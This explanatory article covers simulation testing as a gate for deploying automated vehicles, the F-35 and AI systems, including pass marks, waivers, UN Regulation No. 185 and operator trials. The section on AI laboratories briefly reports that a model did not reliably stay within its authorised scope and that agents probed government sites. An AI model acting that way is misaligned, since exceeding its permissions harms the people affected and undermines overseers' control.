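# Simulation testing as a condition for deploying AI systems, and how its results depend on assumed capabilities

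## What a simulation gate is and what it assumes

A simulation gate is a rule that a project may not take its next step until its system has met stated criteria in simulated trials. Regulators, armed forces and companies run such trials on automated cars, combat aircraft and, more recently, language models, the systems that generate text for chatbots and software agents. In some trials a computer controls every vehicle and person, while others put real people at the controls in simulated surroundings. In June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers will have to show through simulation, track tests and real-world trials that their systems perform at least as well as a competent human driver.

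Gates matter most at a commitment point, a decision that is hard or impossible to reverse. Fixing a system's requirements is one, because suppliers design and price their work to meet them. Starting production is another. For the F-35 fighter, the US Defense Department's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) approved a test plan with 64 simulated missions, whose results were to inform the decision on full-rate production. Publishing a language model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) is perhaps the clearest case, because nobody can recall the copies.

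Whoever builds a simulated trial has to decide how fast a pedestrian walks, how alert an operator is and how much skill an attacker has. Each such value or rule is a capability assumption. The same system can pass under one set of assumptions and fail under another.

### Terms

Testers run a system in scenarios. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the European Union's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, defines a scenario as a sequence or combination of situations used to assess the safety requirements. For example, a van might brake hard on a wet street while a cyclist pulls out beside it.

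The operating domain, which engineers usually call the operational design domain, is the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work. For a driverless shuttle, it might be one fixed route through a town, by daylight, below 40 km/h, with no snow on the ground. According to the law firm Sidley's description of a draft of the UN rules, a manufacturer has to specify geographic limits, road types and speed limits, weather and lighting, and the other traffic. A test result applies only within the domain, so a shuttle that passes every daylight scenario has not been cleared to drive at night.

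Verification, validation and accreditation apply to the simulator. The US Department of Defense's instruction on them (DoD, 2024) defines verification as determining that a model accurately represents its developer's description and specifications. If the developers of the shuttle simulator specified brakes that slow the vehicle by 6 metres per second every second (6 m/s²), verification checks that the simulated shuttle slows at that rate. Validation is determining how accurately the model represents the real world, from the perspective of its intended use. To validate the braking, someone could brake the real shuttle on wet cobbles and measure how quickly it slows. If it slowed at only 4 m/s², the simulator would match its specification but overstate the shuttle's braking on that surface.

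Accreditation is the official certification that a simulator is acceptable for a specific purpose. An authority might accept the shuttle simulator for judging emergency stops but not for judging whether standing passengers fall over. The DoD manual *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) forbids accreditation until verification and validation are complete for the intended evaluation in the intended region of operation. Engineers also use "verification" and "validation" for checks on the AI system itself, since a shuttle that meets its written specification may still not suit the town that bought it.

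A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The UN proposal, as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises it, requires the manufacturer to document a safety case showing that the system can safely perform the entire driving task. For the shuttle, the main claim would be that it is safe on its route. The supporting evidence would be the simulated emergency stops, evidence that the simulator's brakes behave like the real ones, and some weeks of trials on the street. An assessor using a safety case judges the whole argument, so the weight given to a simulated pass depends on how well the other evidence supports trusting the simulator.

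### Reasons for testing in simulation

The most obvious reason to simulate is that some real tests would be too dangerous. Testers can't send children running in front of a prototype car to see whether it stops. Many dangerous events are also rare, and the Defense Department's manual on AI-enabled and autonomous systems, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), tells test planners to include simulation for "infrequent and dangerous conditions". Military testers also seldom have access to the enemy's equipment. The manual on simulators lists this as a reason to simulate, along with missions too large or too unsafe to stage and friendly forces that are unavailable.

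Real trials can also be too slow. The European Commission gives 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation as an indicative criterion for bringing automated vehicles to market. At that rate, a single vehicle driving continuously would take more than 1,100 years on average to reach one death. A fleet of a thousand doing the same would need over a year, and by then the developer would probably have changed the software. Sometimes the system to be tested doesn't exist yet. A buyer who must write the requirements for an AI assistant years before anyone builds it can only have a person or a script play the assistant's part in a simulator.

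Simulators tend to be hardest to validate for the events where they are most needed. Validation requires real-world data, and people have the least data on events that are too dangerous, rare or slow to stage.

### From military simulators to language models

A 1994 US Department of Defense directive required accreditation for simulations that supported the department's major decision-making bodies. A 1996 instruction set out the procedures, and the September 2024 instruction descends from it. Combat aviation went furthest in simulating the cockpit, with an F-35 mission simulator that connected a human pilot to the aircraft's own software. The department's December 2024 manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems excludes generative AI, which includes language models, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. The manual is to cover both once the test procedures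 have matured.

Rules for road vehicles followed. The European regulation of August 2022 includes principles for judging the credibility of the software tools manufacturers use to test their driving systems. At its session of 22–26 June 2026, the UN forum adopted a regulation that GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as No. 185. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), published the same month, describes how the company replays recent real conversations with a candidate model to forecast the model's behaviour after release, as a complement to adversarial testing.

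### Benchmarks and limited releases

People also test AI systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. In a question-and-answer benchmark, the system's first answer doesn't affect the second question, whereas in most simulations the system's actions change what happens next. A car that brakes late faces different traffic two seconds later, and a customer-service agent that issues a wrong refund then has to deal with a customer who already has the money.

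*How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?*, a 2026 guide from Singapore's AI Safety Institute (AISI), gives a related reason why a strong score on a public leaderboard does not show fitness for deployment. The score measures the model alone, and the model may still fail once a developer adds company data, filters, search tools and multi-turn conversations. A model that invents a historical fact on a benchmark might invent a refund policy as a shop's chatbot. The institute therefore advises evaluators to reproduce production conditions, including the tools and the memory of earlier sessions, and to isolate the test from live systems, which amounts to running a simulation. Benchmarks have the advantage of needing few assumptions about how other people behave, because they leave those people out.

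In a limited release, the developer gives the real system to a few thousand users, or runs twenty cars in one district, and monitors the results. Real users replace the assumed ones, which is a large gain, but mistakes can now injure or defraud people. The test also covers only the people who take part. Volunteers may be more careful than later customers, and a serious attacker may wait until the system protects something worth stealing. A limited release also can't inform a commitment made before the system exists. Developers often need both simulation and a limited release, and the UN rules require tests before deployment and monitoring on the road afterwards.

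### The verdict in symbols

Let *a* stand for the list of capability assumptions in a simulation, and let *R(a)* be the risk that testers estimate by running the system under those assumptions. The risk may be deaths per hour of driving, the share of missions lost or the rate of wrong refunds. Let *L* be the limit that the regulator or developer has fixed beforehand. The gate passes the system if

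*R(a) ≤ L*

and otherwise stops it. A false pass occurs when the estimate lies at or below the limit while the true risk in use lies above it. It can arise from too few runs, from an unfaithful simulator, or from a wrong *a*.

An unsafe system can pass by chance alone. Suppose *L* is the Commission's 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, and a driving system's true rate is ten times higher, at one death per million hours. There is a 37 per cent probability that nobody dies in a million simulated hours. If nobody does, a tester who divides deaths by hours would report an estimated risk of zero. Enough additional runs would make this error very unlikely.

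Running more simulations does not make an inaccurate simulator more accurate. If the software never renders low sun shining into a camera, even a billion runs will not show whether glare impairs the car's vision. Fixing the simulator requires comparing it with the real world and correcting the differences.

*a* can be wrong even when the simulator's physics is perfect. For an automated car turning into traffic, the Commission assumes that an approaching driver reacts within 1.5 seconds and has to brake at no more than 3 m/s². If the car pulls out and stalls 60 metres ahead of a driver doing 50 km/h, a driver with the assumed values stops after about 53 metres, and the run counts as safe. If the driver takes 2.5 seconds to react because he was looking at his phone, and brakes at the same rate, he needs 67 metres and hits the car at roughly 23 km/h. The simulator computes both stops correctly,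 and the results differ only because of the assumed reaction time.

It is sometimes hard to tell an unfaithful simulator from a wrong assumption, since a figure for tyre grip could belong to either. A workable test is to correct the figure and run the simulation again. If the result now matches the real world, the error was in *a*; otherwise, it is in the simulator. Errors in *a* can also make a test too strict as well as too lenient. Testers who assume only careless drivers and brilliant attackers may block a system that was good enough, which does harm when the alternative is a worse system or a tired human.

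### Five kinds of capability assumption

The entries in *a* fall into five groups, according to whose or what ability they describe.

- The AI itself: the Commission assumes that an automated vehicle needs 0.1 seconds to begin emergency braking.
- Its operators: DoD wants testers to evaluate whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour, and a simulation without real users has to put in a figure, for instance that a remote supervisor notices a stalled car within ten seconds.
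- Other people in the scene: the Commission requires a car in town to avoid an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h, a speed that a running child exceeds.
- Opponents and defenders: DoD gives the Defense Intelligence Agency the final word on whether a simulation represents foreign forces accurately, while each US service answers for the representation of its own.
- Equipment and surroundings: the tester of a software agent may assume that its tools always work, although Singapore AISI warns of tools that return malformed output or become unavailable.

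Such assumptions can enter the pass mark as well as the simulated world. The Commission requires an automated vehicle to avoid hitting a car that cuts in front of it, but only when the time left before impact is long enough for an assumed braking performance. The Commission's table of required times fits the expression

*v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2*

where *v* is the closing speed, *β* the strongest braking, *ρ* the delay before braking starts and *τ* the time it takes to build up. At a closing speed of 60 km/h an ordinary automated car, with *β* at 6 m/s², has to avoid every such collision with more than 1.64 seconds in hand. For a vehicle carrying standing or unbelted passengers the Commission sets *β* at 2.4 m/s², and the line moves to 3.63 seconds. A crash with three seconds in hand is therefore a failure for the car, while for the bus it falls outside the requirement.

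The European Commission makes the manufacturer responsible for justifying these numbers. Where a manufacturer chooses the values for its own scenarios, it must support them with evidence such as data collection campaigns, studies of real accidents and evaluations of realistic driving behaviour. It may even depart from the Commission's own parameters if it documents its assumptions and supports them with monitoring data from vehicles in service. Part of the evidence for an assumption can therefore arrive only after the first vehicles have passed the gate and are on the road.

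## Setting the stages, pass marks and points of commitment

A team planning its gates can start by listing the decisions that will be hard to reverse, then work out what it needs to know before making each one. A town that wants a driverless shuttle faces at least four such decisions.

| Commitment | Why it is hard to reverse | What the town needs to know first | Suitable trials |
|---|---|---|---|
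| Writing the requirements | Suppliers design and price to them | How much a remote supervisor can handle, and so how much the shuttle must do alone | Operator trials with a person or script standing in for the AI |
| Ordering thirty shuttles | A hardware fault means thirty refits | Whether the sensors and brakes suit the route | Software-only runs, then a prototype on a closed site |
| Opening to passengers | Nobody can undo an injury | Whether shuttle and supervisor are safe together | Operator trials with the real software, then closed-site trials |
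| Updating the software | All thirty vehicles change at once | Whether the update breaks something that worked | The software-only runs again, then a few vehicles |

A thousand simulated emergency stops help the town decide whether to order vehicles with those brakes, but they don't show how many vehicles one supervisor can watch. The trials also have to finish before the town decides, so each commitment sets a deadline for the simulation work as well as for the shuttle.

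Teams easily leave updates off the list because an update looks simple to reverse. DOT&E reported for fiscal year 2020 that changes meant to fix faults or add capabilities in the F-35 programme often made the software unstable or damaged other functions. Final versions reached combat units with little or no testing. The programme had planned four test builds over six months for one release, which took twelve builds and about thirteen months. A schedule that allows no time for failed builds puts pressure on whoever runs the last gate.

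### The order of the stages

The usual order is software-only runs, operator trials, trials on a closed site and then a limited release. A computer can run ten thousand simulated street crossings overnight, while an operator trial takes a supervisor's afternoon and a closed site needs vehicles, dummies and the right weather. This order removes most bad versions before anyone spends money on testing them or is put at physical risk by them.

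Each later stage also replaces some assumptions with measurements. Suppose the software-only runs assume that a remote supervisor notices a stalled shuttle within 10 seconds, but the operator trials show that tired supervisors take 25. The team should repeat the software-only runs using 25 seconds. If it moves on to the closed site without doing so, its software-only pass is based on a figure it knows is wrong. The team should do the same with braking distances measured on the closed site and passenger behaviour observed in the limited release.

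A language model that answers customers might be tested first with simulated customers, then with human reviewers supervising it in a mock-up of their work, then with the company's own staff, and then with a few hundred invited customers. The staff-only stage is less closed than a test track, because a model with internet access can reach people outside the company.

The order changes when a commitment comes before the AI exists. A town that is still writing its requirements starts with operator trials that use a stand-in for the AI.

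Stages need entry conditions as well as pass marks, so that a team doesn't use scarce trials on a version it is about to replace. DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* for fiscal year 2024 describes three levels of flight test. Testers can fly capability test events with early software to see how a new function behaves. Mission area trials usually take place within large exercises. Dedicated operational tests generally use the final software and need DOT&E's approval. In February 2023 DOT&E approved only four weapons events from one test plan, because the final software, aircraft modifications and instruments weren't ready. It approved more that October. The test team halted testing in February 2024, citing two critical faults and unstable software.

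### Pass marks and waivers

A team should write down its pass marks before it sees any results, because afterwards it is too easy to excuse a narrow failure, especially when a launch date is close. For the shuttle, the team would record the measure (say, collisions with pedestrians per thousand runs), the limit *L*, the number of runs, the versions of the software and the simulator, and the assumptions *a*. A shuttle that fails with a supervisor who takes 25 seconds to respond may pass with one who takes 10, so a team that may change *a* after seeing the results can get its pass without changing *L*.

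The written mark also needs a rule for retests. Suppose a bad version has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. If the team may try ten times, with independent runs each time, the chance of at least one pass is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40,

or 40 per cent. One remedy is to count the failed attempts in the final result. Another is to allow a retest only after a documented change to the system, on runs that the developers haven't seen.

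Often nobody knows the right pass mark for a new kind of system. A team can hold unscored rehearsals to learn what range of results is plausible, then fix the mark before the scored trials begin. F-35 testers make this distinction when they call the formal trials "runs for score".

Even a carefully chosen pass mark can turn out to be wrong. A regulator might learn halfway through that one scenario is physically impossible, or a town might need the shuttle during a flood. The plan should therefore name in advance who may waive a mark. That person shouldn't be responsible for the project's budget or schedule, because a project manager who can waive a mark by email can treat it as only a target. A waiver should be in writing, with a reason, an end date and limits on use. For instance, the town could let the shuttle run without its ice trials until 1 November, provided it stays in the depot whenever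 the temperature falls below 3 °C.

### What a late gate costs

Let *p* be the probability that the design has a serious fault, and *q* the probability that the gate reveals a fault if there is one. A repair costs *C₁* before the commitment and *C₂* afterwards, while waiting for the gate costs *D*. On money alone, waiting pays when

*p q (C₂ − C₁) > D*.

Suppose moving a sensor costs €50,000 while the shuttle is still being designed, but €20,000 per vehicle, or €600,000 in total, once the town has thirty of them. Waiting three months for the trials costs €60,000. If the gate catches every fault, the town should wait if it thinks a fault is more than about 11 per cent likely. If the gate catches only half of them, the threshold rises to about 22 per cent. On financial costs alone, a weak simulator is therefore a reason to commit earlier as well as to distrust a pass. A fault that could kill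 a passenger justifies waiting even if it is much less likely.

A late gate also changes how people treat the result. If the shuttle fails before the order, the drawings go back for revision, but once thirty shuttles are paid for, a fail leaves them idle, and the councillors who ordered them will question whether the pass mark was too strict. Late trials can still guide repairs and show where not to use the system.

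The F-35's engine shows how expensive it can be to learn of a problem late. According to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2024), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the manufacturer Lockheed Martin found in 2008 that cooling the aircraft's systems would take more air pressure from the engine than planned. When it asked for a design change in 2013, officials judged that it was too late because the engine's design and verification were already complete. They kept the engine and accepted more wear, which added $38 billion to the estimated life-cycle cost. A simulation gate before the requirements were final might have caught this kind of fault, although this one was not found at such a gate.

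### The F-35 simulation trials

Although the F-35 is a fighter flown by a human pilot and not an AI system, its simulation trials are worth studying because public records show when the testers expected the results, when they got them, and how many aircraft existed by then.

The trials took place in the Joint Simulation Environment, the mission simulator at a naval air station in Maryland. Pilots defended against enemy aircraft in eleven of the 64 missions and against cruise missiles in 22, according to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* for fiscal year 2021. Each of the other 31 combined attacks on aircraft, ground targets and air defences. The simulator could present modern enemy systems in numbers that no test range had, and DOT&E called it the only adequate venue short of actual combat against a near-peer enemy.

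In 2015 the programme office took over the simulator from Lockheed Martin and expected to finish it in 2017. The completion date then slipped by nearly a year every year for six years. According to DOT&E, the government team had underestimated how much work it would take to integrate and accredit something so complex. An independent review in May 2021 concluded that the simulator needed more money and staff. DOT&E still required the simulator to be validated against flight data and accredited before any trial counted.

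Accreditation came in September 2023, and the team completed the 64 trials on the 21st of that month. By then, according to Breaking Defense's *F-35 program completes key combat simulations, could pave way for full-rate production* (2023), the factories had built over 900 F-35s, more than a third of the planned US fleet. The programme had expected approval for full-rate production at the end of 2019 but was still officially in low-rate production, which is meant to be the cautious phase before testing ends. However, GAO found that output had been at or near the full rate for several years.

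DOT&E delivered its classified report in February 2024. A Pentagon board considered it on 7 March, and William LaPlante, the department's acquisition chief, approved full-rate production of the F-35 on 12 March. He considered the test results, the applicable laws and the future production strategy, among other things, before deciding, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *At Last*. Seapower's *F-35 Program Achieves Milestone C and Full-Rate Production* called the completed simulator trials a "key gateway" to the approval. The approval came after nearly thirteen years and fifteen batches of production, by DOT&E's count.

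The public can't check whether the F-35 did well in the simulator, because the overall conclusions are blacked out in the version of the test report that the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a campaign group, obtained under freedom-of-information law. The readable parts mostly concern real aircraft and their upkeep. POGO's *F-35 Testing Report Reveals Problems with Production Decisions* reports that the aircraft met only one of the requirements for availability, reliability and maintainability. The gun on the Air Force version could not hit its targets. The programme office replied that the readiness problems were already known and that pilots want to take this fighter to war.

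Two of the readable findings bear on the assumptions behind any simulated mission. The first is that every test sortie by the Air Force version, and 80 per cent of those by the Marine Corps version, flew with stealth features that did not meet the standard. A simulator that gives each aircraft its designed stealth would therefore model a better-maintained aircraft than the ones the testers flew. The second, which Capaccio quoted from the testers in *Declassified Pentagon F-35 study details reliability, security woes for America's costliest weapon*, is that only one trial used an adversary aircraft of the newest generation, although the F-35 is supposed to fight such aircraft. Good results against older opponents would be weaker evidence of how the F-35 would perform in a war with a country that has modern ones.

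US law prohibits full-rate production until the operational tests are over and DOT&E has reported on them, but the Defense Department decides what to do about a bad result. The F-35 therefore had to be tested, but it didn't have to reach a set pass mark. POGO wants a waiting period between the report and the decision, and wants the testers' overall conclusions made public. Either change would help Congress, but neither would have made much difference in 2024, when the commitment was already years old.

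There were reasons to continue production from 2017 to 2023. Stopping would have forced the air forces to keep flying older aircraft, and flight tests since 2018 had supplied real evidence about the new one. Breaking Defense also reported that Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, called the results from people who had trained in the simulator "quite good". A more practical approach than stopping would have been to give the simulator its own budget and deadline from the start, and to tie the size of each production batch to the simulator's progress. As things stood, if the results had shown that changes were needed, hundreds of aircraft might have needed refits.

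The programme then repeated the sequence with a new set of processors, memory and displays. Deliveries of aircraft with the new hardware were due to start in July 2023, but the software didn't work properly on it. The armed services refused to accept the aircraft, and Lockheed Martin parked them. The refusal worked as a gate until July 2024, when the services agreed to take the aircraft with cut-down software. This software let pilots train but switched off combat functions that older F-35s had. DOT&E expected dedicated operational tests of the new configuration about two years after the first deliveries.

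### The stages in UN Regulation No. 185

The UN vehicle forum approved Regulation No. 185, its rules for automated driving, on 24 June 2026, but they do not yet bind anyone. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) still calls the regulation a draft. It will count as adopted and enter into force six months after that notice unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying 1958 agreement object. The regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Its text consists of an April draft and June amendments, which among other things changed the requirements for fallback (what the vehicle does when it can no longer drive normally).

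Under these rules, a manufacturer passes through the following stages.

1. It sets up a safety management system for the whole life of the driving system, from design to retirement, and has it audited. Draft guidance tells the approval authority to check, for instance, that the company's safety policy covers its organisational structure and the risks of its work.
2. It tests the driving system in simulation, on a track and on real roads. The virtual tools have to meet credibility criteria of their own.
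3. It assembles the results into a safety case.
4. Once vehicles are on the road, it monitors them and reports on their safety.

The authority audits the organisation as well as the vehicle because no finite set of tests can cover every street. If a company has no working method for finding and fixing faults, its clean test results deserve less trust. But an audit can't show that a shuttle brakes in time, and a company with excellent paperwork can still have a poor vehicle.

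The regulation sets fewer pass marks than the word "approval" suggests. The Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted the rules told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) makes a similar point about the companion global technical regulation, which sets no single performance figure as a strict threshold.

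There are good reasons not to set the same limits and tests for every vehicle. A limit written for a motorway lorry would make little sense for a shuttle in a pedestrian zone, and engineers would soon learn to build for a fixed list of tests. The manufacturer then does much of the work of choosing marks and has to persuade the authority that they are strict enough. An authority that first sees the marks in the finished safety case can't easily tell whether the manufacturer chose them before or after seeing the results. It could ask for the marks and the assumptions behind them at the start of the trials.

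The choice of authority matters too, because countries in the 1958 agreement recognise each other's approvals. When Switzerland asked which authorities have to meet the regulation's competence requirements, the British representative answered that only the authority granting the approval does. If that authority judges poorly, vehicles it should not have approved could be driven in many other countries.

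Even the definitions contain assumptions about capabilities. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) records that in May 2026 an expert from the organisation Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users. The draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists. Some experts worried that the wider definition might require cars to respond to insects, and the group postponed the question until July.

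The drafters are already working on a second phase. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission circulated candidate amendments on 2 October 2026 that would add an emergency recovery plan for failures affecting a whole fleet. For example, a faulty update could give every vehicle the same fault on the same night.

### Release and training gates at AI laboratories

AI companies mostly set their own gates, and they can change them. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) describes OpenAI's decision to drop the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its main model, after tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the scope of what it was authorised to do. The result came before release, the commitment that mattered most to the public, so OpenAI could still act on it. Cancelling a launch is expensive,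 but much less so than recalling an agent that thousands of firms have built into their work.

Training, like release, is a commitment point for such a model, because it is expensive and a model that can use tools may do harm before anyone decides to sell it. OpenAI proposed in September that frontier training runs, those for the most capable models, should continue only with a safety case. The company had by then paused training of its latest models. The Associated Press reported, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026), that OpenAI would resume when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Outsiders would find that confidence hard to check. A safety case would be more useful if it stated, before the run restarted, which results would stop it again.

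Anthropic moved the other way in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its safety commitments. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. The argument for the change is that a pause by one company may do little good if a less careful rival carries on. The drawback is that the rule now depends on an estimate of what competitors can do, and they keep much of that secret, so two honest managers could disagree about whether to pause over the same model with the same missing safeguards.

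Only the first of these three cases depended on a test result, and it may or may not have been a simulation gate. "Internal tests" could mean a mock-up of a company's network or supervised work on live systems. In a mock-up, a model that exceeds its authority harms nobody, but the result depends on how well the mock-up imitates real work. OpenAI's proposal concerns a safety case, which can include simulated trials. Anthropic's old pledge was a rule about when to stop, and its force depended on the tests used to judge the safeguards.

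In September both companies also promised to admit outside evaluators, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Evaluators inside a laboratory could see whether it changed a pass mark after the results came in. They would also need a veto to stop a release, or at least the right to publish their objections before it went ahead.

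## Operator trials, first with a stand-in and then with the real system

A buyer who runs operator trials with a stand-in, before the AI exists, needs to run them again once the developer has built it. The real system will make different mistakes from the stand-in, and operators may react to them differently. Teams may want to skip the second trials because they passed the first.

### Playing the part of the AI

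In the early method, called "Wizard of Oz", participants think they are working with a machine, but a hidden person controls it. Hohenstein, Larson and colleagues combined this method with a video-conferencing platform and controlled content, so that people could study human-AI collaboration without the considerable technical skill needed to build a real AI system. *Vero* (Schecter, Hohenstein and colleagues, 2023) develops the approach into a method for studying remote teams.

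A buyer can use the same method to write requirements. Suppose the town with the driverless shuttles wants software that watches the cameras on all thirty vehicles and alerts a remote supervisor to hazards such as a coat caught in a door. No supplier has written it yet. The testers prepare several hours of simulated camera footage, note where every hazard occurs, and seat a supervisor at a mock-up of the console. They then decide which hazards the imaginary software will detect, how long each alert takes to arrive, and how many false alarms to include. A script can send the alerts on schedule, but if supervisors can ask the software questions, a hidden person playing the software works better because nobody can foresee every question.

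The hidden person is often more capable than the software she stands in for. She remembers what happened an hour ago and knows that a plastic bag in the road is harmless. If she answers freely, the trial measures how well supervisors work with an intelligent colleague. The testers can restrict her to the camera images the software would receive and a list of permitted replies, and schedule her mistakes in advance. Response times must also be realistic. If she takes eight seconds to type a reply, the software will seem slow, while a script that answers instantly may be faster than anything a supplier can deliver.

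A script's mistakes can also follow an unrealistic pattern. If it misses one hazard in twenty at random, supervisors face isolated misses. Real software that detects hazards poorly in rain might miss five in one wet hour and none for the rest of the week. Both could detect 95 per cent of hazards overall, but a supervisor who can cope with a single miss may not cope with five in an hour.

Testers should run the trial at several performance levels, such as 85, 90 and 95 per cent of hazards detected, each with few and with many false alarms. The town can then set its requirement at the level where supervisors cope, and it will know how much worse the results are if a supplier falls three points short. A trial at only one level relies on a guess, possibly taken from a supplier's brochure, about how well software that doesn't exist yet will perform.

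### How an AI's errors affect people's decisions

People's beliefs about an AI's accuracy may matter as well as the accuracy itself. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues report three preregistered experiments in which participants judged whether two faces belonged to the same person, with AI predictions to help them. The researchers varied the AI's stated accuracy, the proportion of pairs that did not match, and whether the AI gave only a yes-or-no answer or added a similarity rating.

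A tester has to settle all three for any stand-in trial, often without noticing. The proportion of mismatches is the easiest to get wrong. A border officer might see one impostor in several thousand travellers, but a trial with that proportion would take weeks, so testers are likely to use far more impostors. Participants who meet an impostor every few minutes will probably look harder than an officer who hasn't seen one all year.

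Two AIs with the same accuracy can make different kinds of mistake. In an experiment on labelling blood vessels, researchers simulated three models with equal accuracy but different rates of true positives and true negatives. Participants decided whether blood was flowing in each vessel or had stalled. They completed 150 trials, first alone and then with a model's recommendations. All had done the task before, but some were much better than others. The recommendations could help, but the result depended partly on the user's expertise. A single accuracy figure is therefore a poor specification for a stand-in, and a trial with experts may mislead a buyer whose operators will be beginners.

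Researchers have estimated that automation may not be worth using if it is right less than about 70 per cent of the time. They have generally considered false alarms more damaging than misses to the joint performance of operator and system. One likely reason is that an operator who has checked ten false alarms in a row may ignore the eleventh alert even if it is real. Neither finding gives a usable pass mark for a shuttle console, because the consequences of a miss and the time needed to check an alert differ from job to job.

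### The detection-and-response example

Suppose the town requires that the software and its supervisor together deal with at least 90 per cent of hazards. Let *d* be the share of hazards that the software detects, and *r* the share of those alerts on which the supervisor takes the correct action in time. If supervisors never notice a hazard that the software has missed, the share of hazards they deal with is

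*C = d × r*.

In the early trials, the stand-in detects 95 per cent of hazards and supervisors act correctly on 98 per cent of the alerts. *C* is therefore 0.95 × 0.98, or 93.1 per cent, and the requirement looks achievable. The town signs a contract, but the supplier's finished software detects 90 per cent of hazards and raises many more false alarms than the stand-in did. Supervisors become slower and more doubtful, and act correctly on only 90 per cent of real alerts.

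| | Hazards detected | Correct action on alerts | Hazards dealt with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-in | 95% | 98% | 93.1% |
| Built software, if supervisors had behaved as before | 90% | 98% | 88.2% |
| Built software with real supervisors | 90% | 90% | 81.0% |

The number of hazards that nobody deals with rises from 69 to 190 per thousand. A team that tested the finished software alone and kept the old figure for supervisors would expect 88.2 per cent of hazards to be dealt with. It might treat the shortfall as small enough for a waiver, although the true shortfall is five times as large.

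At 90 per cent detection, supervisors would have to act correctly on every alert to meet the requirement. The town could ask for more sensitive software, but that usually brings more false alarms. If a version detected 97 per cent of hazards but its false alarms reduced correct responses to 85 per cent of alerts, the overall rate would be only 82.5 per cent. A version that detected 88 per cent and kept correct responses at 97 per cent would reach 85.4 per cent. The supplier can't find the better setting by testing the software alone.

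The formula is slightly too pessimistic, because supervisors do notice some things for themselves. If they catch a share *u* of the hazards that the software misses, then

*C = dr + (1 − d)u*.

If *u* is 30 per cent, the result becomes 94.6 per cent for the stand-in and 84 per cent for the built system, which still fails. The value of *u* may fall over time, since people who trust an alert system have less reason to watch the screens.

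### Choosing the operators

The figure for *r* applies to the people who took part in the trial. If a town's engineers test the console on each other, they will get a better result than a new supervisor on a night shift. A company that wants human reviewers to check a language model's refunds has the same problem. Other language models can play the customers, but the reviewers should be people who do that job, including recent hires.

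Aviation has some of the most detailed advice on choosing operators for trials. *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025), from the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), recommends three to five flight crews for certification tests, including crews from the certification authority. Some pilots should be early in their careers, with about the minimum hours needed to fly the aircraft, and others should have more than 3,000 hours. The sample should include both captains and first officers and, where practical, pilots from at least two or three geographical, cultural or language backgrounds. Height doesn't matter for most purposes, but a test of whether pilots can reach a switch should include people near 5 ft 2 in and 6 ft 3 in.

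GAMA ranks airline and other operational pilots first for certification tests and the manufacturer's development test pilots last. Its example order for early development is almost the reverse, because test pilots can explain faults to engineers and suggest repairs. A test pilot who helped to design the system or prepare the scenarios should not take part in the formal assessments. GAMA defines a "naïve" pilot partly as one who knows nothing about the test plan beforehand, which excludes some of the people who are easiest to book.

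Manufacturers wrote this voluntary advice, and they allow for cost, confidentiality and availability throughout. Three to five crews is a small sample. If one crew in five would make a certain mistake, a trial with five crews has a 67 per cent chance of showing it, and a trial with three has a 49 per cent chance. If only one crew in twenty would make the mistake, the chance with five crews falls to 23 per cent. A trial of this size can reveal common misunderstandings but is too small to establish that crews respond correctly 98 per cent of the time.

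When a test concerns only one pilot's responses, GAMA allows a "confederate" pilot, briefed on the script, to fly with each of three to five participants. The confederate is another kind of stand-in and gives the testers more control, but his behaviour also becomes a capability assumption. If he is always calm and helpful, the trial won't show how a participant manages with a confused colleague.

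### Workload, surprise and combined failures

A trial should give operators as much work as the real job will. A supervisor who watches one simulated shuttle may deal with a stuck door in 8 seconds. With thirty shuttles, a ringing telephone and a complaint from a bus driver, she may take 40 seconds. Trials should also include quiet shifts, because an operator who has seen nothing happen for three hours may react slowly when something does.

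Surprise is hard to reproduce in a simulator because participants expect something to go wrong. Testers can make failures less predictable by using long uneventful stretches, including sessions in which nothing fails, and varying the kinds of failure. Even so, a given failure can surprise each person only once. If five supervisors each face the same brake fault four times, only five of the twenty responses come from people who were unprepared, and testers should report those five separately.

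Failures also tend to occur together. *AC 25.1309-1B*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on safety assessments for large aircraft, warns that failures that are minor or major on their own may be hazardous or catastrophic in combination. The number of failures may also affect how well the crew performs. A tester can account for this by simulating a cause and letting the simulator produce all its effects. For example, a broken network connection might freeze the video from twelve shuttles, delay their alerts and set off several alarms at once. A trial in which one shuttle stops and nothing else goes wrong would leave out most of what makes the situation difficult for the supervisor.

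### Training and measuring the response

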